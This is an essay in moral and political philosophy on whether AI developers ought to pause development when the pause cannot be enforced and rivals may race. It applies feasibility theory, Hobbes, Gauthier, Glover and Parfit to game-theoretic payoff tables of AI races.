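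Onora O'Neill is concerned about claims that nobody has a duty to meet. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she contrasts rights to be left alone with rights to goods and services. Everyone has a duty not to assault other people, so a victim can identify who failed in that duty. But if people with a right to food go hungry, nobody in particular has failed them unless an institution has assigned the duty to feed them. A public right to protection from dangerous AI has the same problem. The safety principle largely avoids it, because it forbids each developer to build certain systems. It doesn't specify who decides whether a developer has shown its system to be safe, so an agreement or a law would have to name someone. But an institution can assign duties without being able to punish anyone, so O'Neill's argument supports linking principles to institutions more than to enforcement.

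### Why it might not

G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that our most basic principles do not depend on facts. Suppose someone accepts the safety principle because unsafe AI could kill people who had no say in building it. That fact supports the principle only because of a further principle, such as that nobody should expose others to grave danger without a very good reason. This further principle would hold even if AI were harmless. If it depends on some other fact, we can ask why that fact supports it, and so on until we reach a principle that depends on no facts. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* explains that a fact can be a reason to endorse a principle only for someone committed to a more basic principle that connects the two.

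Cohen held that the most basic principles do not depend on facts, including whether anyone can enforce them. Enforceability does matter for **rules of regulation**, which people adopt to produce certain effects. We choose these rules by their likely consequences and can give up some justice for other values, but we do not choose what justice is. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009) explains that Cohen accepted stability as a good reason for choosing one rule of regulation over another, but thought Rawls was wrong to treat it as part of justice.

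Cohen's argument proves less than it seems to, because a principle can be basic in his sense and still contain a condition. Thomas Pogge and Samuel Freeman made this point, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cohen's *Rescuing Justice and Equality*. For example, "If someone can hold your rivals to the same standard, do not build systems you cannot show to be safe" could be a basic principle, since it does not assert that anyone can. Yet it would release every developer whenever enforcement failed. The choice between this version and the unconditional one depends on whether the people in danger have a weaker claim to safety when nobody can enforce it, and it is hard to see why they would.

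David Estlund argues more directly, in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), that unwillingness does not remove a duty. He imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Bill's selfishness obviously doesn't free him from the duty to stop. Estlund then imagines others joining Bill with the same plea, until they include all of humanity. Each case is the same as Bill's, so each should get the same answer. Likewise, if a desire for profit does not release one developer from the safety principle, it does not release any of them when they all share it.

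Estlund uses a similar argument against Rawls. Suppose talented people were bound by nature to resent any society in which less talented people were equally well off, and would stop cooperating with it. Rawls's parties would then have to choose principles that gave talented people more. Estlund agrees that a society might need to make this concession, but he denies that it would be perfectly just. A treaty might likewise have to let the leading developer go faster than the others because it would otherwise refuse to sign, and such a treaty could be sensible without being fair.

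He accepts that some incapacities excuse people. Someone too afraid of heights to cross a glass bridge and save a life may not deserve blame, although they still ought to have crossed. The excuse looks much weaker if they could have crossed to save a cat. A developer has a similarly weak excuse if it stops training when its own agents cause it trouble but says it cannot stop when other people are in danger.

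Schmidtz replies that Bill's problem differs from that of people who have to deal with one another. Bill fails to control himself, whereas a developer that races because its rivals do may control itself perfectly but have no control over them. For people in this position, Schmidtz writes, mutual cooperation is "a possible outcome, but not a possible choice". He illustrates the difference with chess. Moving a pawn is a bad move if the opponent's reply leads to checkmate, but not just because the player panics at the thought of making it.

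This is a good objection to telling a developer that restraint is its best move whatever its rivals do, but a weaker one to the claim that all developers should hold back. When two developers race, each can point out that it cannot change the other's racing, but each could change its own, which is what the other is pointing to. Even if Hobbes was right that nobody has to hold back alone and become prey to the rest, that would excuse only the developers that were willing to hold back if others did.

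### What counts as feasible?

People who reject the safety principle as unenforceable often say that it is not feasible. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, describes several accounts of what this means. Applied to Gan's payoffs, they give different answers:

| Something is feasible if... | One side pauses while the other races | Both pause, with no enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **It would not cost too much** | Doubtful, because it gets 0.6 instead of 1.0 | Yes, because each gets 2.5 instead of 1.0 |
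| **It is likely to happen** | No | No |
| **It would probably succeed if the parties tried** | Yes | Yes, if both tried |
| **It is possible with their present resources, including motivation** | Depends on what can motivate that side | No, if nothing could motivate one of them |

Southwood finds problems with all of these accounts. A proposal can impose heavy burdens and still be worth considering, because every alternative may impose heavier ones. Likelihood is a poor test of feasibility, because Australia could easily invade Tuvalu but almost certainly won't. The account based on trying, which he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed in 2007, does better. But suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot try to rescue someone from water that contains them. He would succeed if he tried, yet many people would say the rescue is not feasible for him. David Wiens's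 account, based on resources, handles this case, but it relies on people's capacity to be motivated, which is almost as hard to define as feasibility.

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about. They distinguish two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule a proposal out. Soft constraints, such as economic incentives and existing institutions, only make success less likely, so some proposals are more feasible than others.

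The payoffs that tempt developers to race are soft constraints, which people can change. Cheaper inspections or a heavier fine would make a pause more feasible, and if the safety principle is correct, governments have a reason to make these changes. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also suggest that an option's greater feasibility is itself a reason to choose it. Southwood doubts this, because a dictatorship has no reason to commit the easier of two equally terrible crimes.

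Southwood also warns that people judge feasibility badly. They may call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they mean only that it is infeasible without higher petrol prices. People can make the same mistake about a pause in AI development. Amodei calls a pause infeasible partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but this reason applies only to a pause that those states do not observe.

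### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The most familiar argument against principles that nobody can enforce uses the slogan that "ought" implies "can":

1. If developers ought to do something, they can do it.
2. If racing is the only equilibrium, developers cannot all refrain from building systems they cannot show to be safe.
3. So if racing is the only equilibrium, it is false that they all ought to refrain.

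Estlund grants the first step for the sake of argument, but others question its importance. Mason (2012) calls the slogan something of a red herring, because principles of justice might help us evaluate a situation without telling anyone what to do about it. Southwood distinguishes between using a principle to decide what to do and using it to hold people to account. It is pointless to plan on doing something infeasible, but it can be reasonable to criticise people for not doing it, especially if they made it infeasible. Someone who deliberately burns a borrowed first edition of Newton's *Principia* can't return it, but its owner still has a complaint. The public would have a similar complaint against developers that raced until no inspector could verify a pause.

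The second step is where the argument goes wrong, because it treats three different claims as one.

Under Estlund's test, people can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. A single developer can refrain from training a model in this sense, because it will succeed if it tries. It does not need to know how to make AI safe, because it can comply by not building the system. The principle may demand too much if it asks a developer to pause alone, but the developer can still comply.

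A group can do something together only if each member can do their part, but that isn't always enough. Eleven people who can each play football may be unable to play as a team. For AI developers, holding back takes much less coordination than playing football does. If every developer tried to stop and none gave up, they would all stop. Proving to one another that they had stopped would be harder, but the safety principle requires them only to hold back, not to prove it.

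An equilibrium result describes what developers will do, given their incentives. Racing is the only equilibrium of Gan's one-shot game, but his table also includes an outcome in which both sides pause. Anyone who draws up such a table has already assumed that each side can pause, because pausing is one of the two options. So the result that both will race cannot show that they are unable to pause.

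The argument needs another premise to get from what developers will do to what they can do. One candidate is that people cannot act against their incentives. Wiens has challenged Estlund's view that someone can do a thing they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*. In a separate article, Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails but points the way to a better one. Winning this dispute would not be enough for a critic of the safety principle. A payoff table lists what a company would gain by racing, but companies can turn down gains, so the table is not evidence that they are unable to stop.

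The payoffs may also depend on what people think is right. Engineers who believe that racing is wrong may refuse to work for a company that races, which makes racing less attractive. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2020), in *Do Normative Facts Matter . . . to What Is Feasible?*, argue more generally that what we can accomplish depends partly on values. If so, a critic cannot settle what is feasible before asking what developers ought to do.

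A more promising premise is that competition removes developers that hold back. Each developer could pause today, but those that did might lose their investors, staff and customers and be out of business within five years, leaving only the others. Universal restraint would then be possible for a while but impossible to keep up, and a treaty needs it to last. This claim about markets needs evidence from outside the game, and it is much less plausible when a law slows all the competitors at once. Even if it is true, it shows only that the industry as a whole cannot keep up its restraint. Each developer can still refuse to build an unsafe system, which is all the principle requires of it.

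### When is a rule worth adopting?

Incentives matter much more when someone has to choose a rule, because a rule is useful only if it changes what people do. In *The Feasibility Issue* (2007), Brennan and Pettit complain that philosophers often compare institutions on the assumption that everyone will comply with them. They want philosophers to share economists' concern with incentive compatibility. A legislator who took this advice would compare a pause and a race as complete packages, each with its own inspections, penalties and expected breaches, instead of assuming that everyone would keep the pause.

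It is consistent to say that developers ought to follow a principle but that nobody ought to adopt it as a rule. Estlund shows this with an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, so many philosophers think he ought not to accept. A duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do the first without the second. In the same way, developers might have a duty to sign a pause and keep it, even if it would be a mistake to have them sign one they were going to break.

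Whether someone's expected failure is a good reason also depends on who is deciding. Southwood points out that an editor may decide not to send Procrastinate a paper because he will not finish the review, but it is quite different for Procrastinate to excuse himself on the same grounds. Similarly, a government can reasonably refuse to rely on a developer's promise because it expects the developer to break it, but the developer can't use its own unreliability as an argument against making the promise.

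One might still think that nobody should adopt a rule without being able to enforce it. Southwood mentions this idea, which he calls the feasible enforcement thesis, as one way in which feasibility might matter. Gan's payoffs show why it is too strict. Suppose that two parties adopt a pause with no inspections or penalties. Each is either honest, in which case it pauses, or a cheat, in which case it races. Without the rule, both would race. The results depend on how likely each party is to be honest:

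| Chance that each party is honest | Honest party's expected payoff | Cheat's expected payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |
| **10%** | 0.79 | 1.22 | 36% |
| **50%** | 1.55 | 2.10 | 23% |
| **90%** | 2.31 | 2.98 | 12% |

An honest party does better with this unenforced rule than without it as long as its rival has at least a 21 percent chance of being honest. The public is safer in every row, because some restraint is less dangerous than none. A rule can therefore be worth adopting even if many parties break it.

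The breaches harm the honest parties. A party that pauses while its rival cheats is worse off than it would be with no rule, and the cheater takes control of the technology. If each party has a 50 percent chance of being honest, this happens in half of all pairs. In Gan's numbers, a lone racer is also equally dangerous whoever it is. But a company willing to break a safety rule is probably more careless than average, and the rule would make it more likely to win.

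These losses can grow, because cheats do better than honest parties in every row. Investors may move their money to developers that break the rule, and boards may replace executives who keep it. If the chance of honesty falls below 21 percent, honest parties would be better off without the rule. Tougher enforcement could stop honesty from declining, but Pettit warned in *Republicanism* (1997) that penalties designed for the worst offenders can alienate people who would have complied anyway. Inspections that treat every developer as a suspect could therefore reduce the goodwill that an imperfect rule depends on.

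A rule can also protect honest developers by requiring less of them. A developer that keeps to a wait like Anthropic's 14 days loses little if its rivals do not wait, so honest developers could follow such a rule for a long time. But a short wait does not stop anyone from building a system they cannot show to be safe. Legislators who adopted it because they could not enforce anything stricter would still have a reason to fund better inspections and then tighten the rule.

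## What should a developer do when others do not comply?

A developer may think a limit is right and still expect its rivals to ignore it. In Gan's table, a developer whose rival races gets a payoff of 0.6 if it pauses and 1.0 if it races, so it does better for itself by racing. But the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if only the rival races and 40 percent if both do, so the public is safer if the developer pauses.

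### Bound in conscience, but not always in action

Thomas Hobbes considered people in this position in *Leviathan* (1651). His laws of nature are rules for staying alive, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements. In chapter 14, he says people have a duty to give up their freedom for the sake of peace only if others are willing to do the same. In chapter 15, he adds that the laws always bind in conscience, so people must sincerely want everyone to follow them. They do not always bind in action, because someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But Hobbes holds that anyone who breaks the laws despite having good security that others will follow them is seeking war.

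On this view, a developer with lawless rivals may race, but it must keep working for conditions that would let everyone stop. For example, it would have to support inspections of itself and slow down once its rivals verifiably had. Hobbes also thought that nobody is a fit judge in their own case, which is a reason not to let a developer decide alone whether its rivals can be trusted.

Hobbes's argument permits racing only for self-preservation, when complying alone would threaten a person with "certain ruin". In Gan's table, by contrast, a side that joins a race lowers its own chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 60 percent, and does so only because it values a share of control. A government that expected its rival to conquer it might meet Hobbes's test, but a company that expected to lose customers would not.

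Hobbes also answers a character he calls the fool, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays, even if the other side has already done its part. Hobbes replies that people who break their word lose the allies they need, and that those who get away with it are lucky. But the fool has in mind a breach that brings enough power to make allies unnecessary, which Hobbes says nobody can reasonably expect to succeed. In Gan's game, a secret advance would succeed 68 percent of the time under the weakest inspections that deter it.

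### Cooperating with those who cooperate

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, gives the fool a different answer. A **straightforward maximiser** always does whatever is best for itself, while a **constrained maximiser** keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep them too. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers do better, because they can make agreements that nobody would make with straightforward maximisers.

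A constrained maximiser races against a rival that is certain to race. The disposition matters when a developer is unsure about its rival, and its value then depends on how well developers can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose half of them are constrained maximisers. When two of these meet, they recognise each other with probability p, and then both pause. A constrained maximiser that meets a straightforward one is fooled with probability q, and pauses while the other races. In all other cases both race. With Gan's payoffs, the expected payoff is 1 + 0.75p − 0.2q for a constrained maximiser and 1 + 1.1q for a straightforward one, so the constrained maximiser does better only if p is more than about 1.7 times q. If only one developer in ten is constrained, p must be almost four times q. Evaluators who made honest developers easier to recognise would therefore raise the expected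 payoff of honesty.

Many philosophers think the argument has a gap. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes how Gauthier infers that, because it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit rejected that step. He imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though his actions under its influence are irrational. Likewise, a developer may benefit from being known to keep agreements, but once its rival has paused, it would still gain 0.7 by racing. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing cooperation as constrained maximisation.

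A company's disposition is also less stable than a person's, because a board can replace the executives who hold it. Gauthier's theory also covers only parties that can gain from bargaining with one another. The public faces much of the danger from AI but may have little to offer the developers. The developers could therefore keep a fair agreement with one another to share the profits of a dangerous race.

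### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Some developers make a stronger claim, that taking part in the race makes everyone safer. This argument needs three premises:

- **Replacement:** if the developer stays out, someone else will build the same system at about the same time.
- **Worse hands:** whoever replaces it will be less careful.
- **No acceleration:** its taking part does not speed up the race.

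Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 20 percent chance. If the careless developer is certain to build its system when the careful one stays out, the careful developer halves the risk by taking part. If that replacement is less than 50 percent likely, staying out is safer. If taking part also speeds up the race enough to add 5 percentage points of risk, it is safer only when replacement is more than 75 percent likely. These comparisons assume that the careful developer's system displaces the careless one's. If both are built and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, compared with 20 percent if the careful developer had stayed out.

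The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his cases, you are offered a job developing chemical weapons, and someone else will take it if you refuse. Glover thought the argument very hard to challenge for anyone who, like him, judges decisions by their consequences. On that view, an act that makes no difference is not wrong, but people often think their acts make no difference when they do.

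Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, describes one such mistake, which he calls a size illusion. Saving one person from a famine makes all the difference to that person, even if the famine continues. A developer that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people barely changes the risk but raises the expected number of deaths by 8 million.

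People also overlook harms that are too small to notice on their own. In Glover's example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates, which hold 100 beans each. No villager would notice a single missing bean, but together the bandits take every lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for one lunch. Developers that each skip a little testing to keep up with the others are in much the same position.

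Neither point helps if a replacement would do the same harm. In a similar case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, but Parfit argues that both act wrongly because together they kill. Two reckless developers therefore cannot each be excused by the other's recklessness. This does not show that a careful developer should stay out if its participation would lower the danger. Glover considers a principle that would require it to stay out. He names the principle after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. A developer that followed this principle while the danger to everyone doubled would be putting its own innocence ahead of other people's safety.

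In practice, the most doubtful premise is that abstaining would leave the technology to less careful developers. If five developers each join the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, but all five are racing. Outside evaluators could check this belief, but a company usually acts on its own judgment of itself.

### Would a rival follow?

*Against racing to AGI* most directly disputes the premise that taking part does not speed up the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the best case for racing. AGI that does what people intend could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so delay would postpone these benefits. Safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with their work. Once AI speeds up AI research, the leader may soon gain a **decisive strategic advantage**, meaning enough power to dominate everyone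 else. If the likely winner is a dictatorship, staying out may seem irresponsible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous achieves little if competition forces the company to release the model anyway. When development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. Better technical safety would not prevent every catastrophe, since a government might start a war to stop its rival from winning. And a small lead may not be decisive, because rivals can steal a model or sabotage the project.

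They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic. They think holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race, and their conclusion depends heavily on this influence. In their revised payoff table, before they turn to deterrence and cooperation, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, unless a side's choice changes what its rival does.

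A developer does not need much influence over a rival for pausing to be worthwhile. With Gan's payoffs, if the rival is certain to race when the developer races, pausing is the better choice as long as it makes the rival at least 21 percent likely to pause too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were not yet in a real race, since they had invested little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. That gives governments some reason to hope that restraint would work. Companies have less reason, because they are already competing hard for customers.

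### What one developer can achieve alone

If the developer is ahead, slowing down can reduce the danger even if the rival ignores its example and keeps racing, because nobody takes the developer's place until the rival catches up.

When the hazard is above the upper cutoff in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader profits from a brief slowdown even if its rival always races. Between the two cutoffs, it can lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader with a small lead, slowing to a safe pace until the rival catches up lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent if the rival never slows. But by their formulas, slowing down also avoids the roughly 6 percent chance of disaster that the leader would create by racing during that time. A company that cared only about profit would refuse to slow down, but giving even modest weight to everyone else's safety would be enough to change its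 decision.

In Gan's model, the leading country can stop capability research completely for 12 months before its rival catches up. If it spends those months on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, the chance falls only to 71 percent. If it continues capability research with 5 percent of its computing power and devotes 25 percent to safety, it keeps its lead and the chance falls to 41 percent.

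These results assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the rival's programme remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. If the rival also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance with the same pause is 47 percent. Publishing safety research may therefore be among the most useful things a developer can do when others do not comply, provided it does not also make the others' models more capable.

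Some kinds of restraint increase the risk of catastrophe when a rival keeps racing. In Gan's example, limiting the leader's researchers to models that are some months old raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent, and a monthly ceiling on risk raises it to 97 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly in the late stages, when its AI is already very capable, so the rival can catch up at the most dangerous point. Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the first rule, though it is much shorter.

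A leading company can achieve less by slowing down than the leading country in Gan's model. Its rivals may be only weeks behind and do most of their own research, so they would soon overtake it. A mid-ranked developer can achieve even less, since it does not determine how advanced the frontier is.

### Must those who comply make up for those who do not?

If some developers ignore a limit, the others might have to do more to keep the public safe. Liam Murphy argued against requiring this in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He held that benefiting others is a shared project, and that those who do their part need not end up worse off than they would if everyone did. Suppose five developers should each give $1 billion to a safety research fund, and two refuse. The other three would have to give about $1.67 billion each to make up the shortfall, but on Murphy's view they still owe only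 $1 billion each.

Murphy's test does not also excuse racing, even though a developer that pauses alone gets 0.6, much less than the 2.5 it would get under full compliance. Murphy applied the test only to duties to benefit people, and a duty not to endanger them is different. Other people's drunk driving does not entitle anyone to drive drunk. The safety principle, that no developer should build a system it cannot show to be safe, is a duty not to endanger people, so a rival's breach does not cancel it. At most, Murphy's argument implies that a developer need not do extra, such as pausing for twice as long to offset a rival's recklessness.

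Murphy's principle may still require too little. His critics imagine two people who come across two drowning children. One person walks away, and the other saves one child and could easily save the second. The principle seems to allow the rescuer to stop there, which is hard to believe. Likewise, a leading developer that could greatly reduce the danger with little sacrifice would have a poor excuse for doing only its share.

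### Should a company promise what it expects to break?

A developer that wants to hold back may doubt that it will do so under pressure. It resembles Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book and is able to write the review, but would never finish it. Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1986 that he ought to decline the invitation, because what people should choose depends on what they would actually do next. Philosophers call this view **actualism**. Possibilists disagree and say that he ought to accept, because he is able to write the review.

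Actualism gives a company a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause that it expects to abandon. If a rival believed the promise and paused, it would get 0.6 when the company went back to racing, instead of the 1.0 it would get if neither paused. But the view seems too lenient, because a company could escape any demanding promise by predicting that it would break it.

Companies have more options than the professor, and the best one depends on why they expect to break their promise. A company that would abandon a pause only because its rivals were racing can write that condition into the promise, as Anthropic did in June after dropping its unconditional pledge. Such a condition will not help a company that expects to give in to its investors. That company could give up the power to decide before it makes the promise, for example by giving an independent custodian control of its computing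 clusters. Until then, it would do better to promise a shorter delay that it will keep.

Chief executives can reasonably plan around a future board that seems likely to abandon the pause, but not around their own expectation that they will abandon it themselves, because that decision is still theirs to make.
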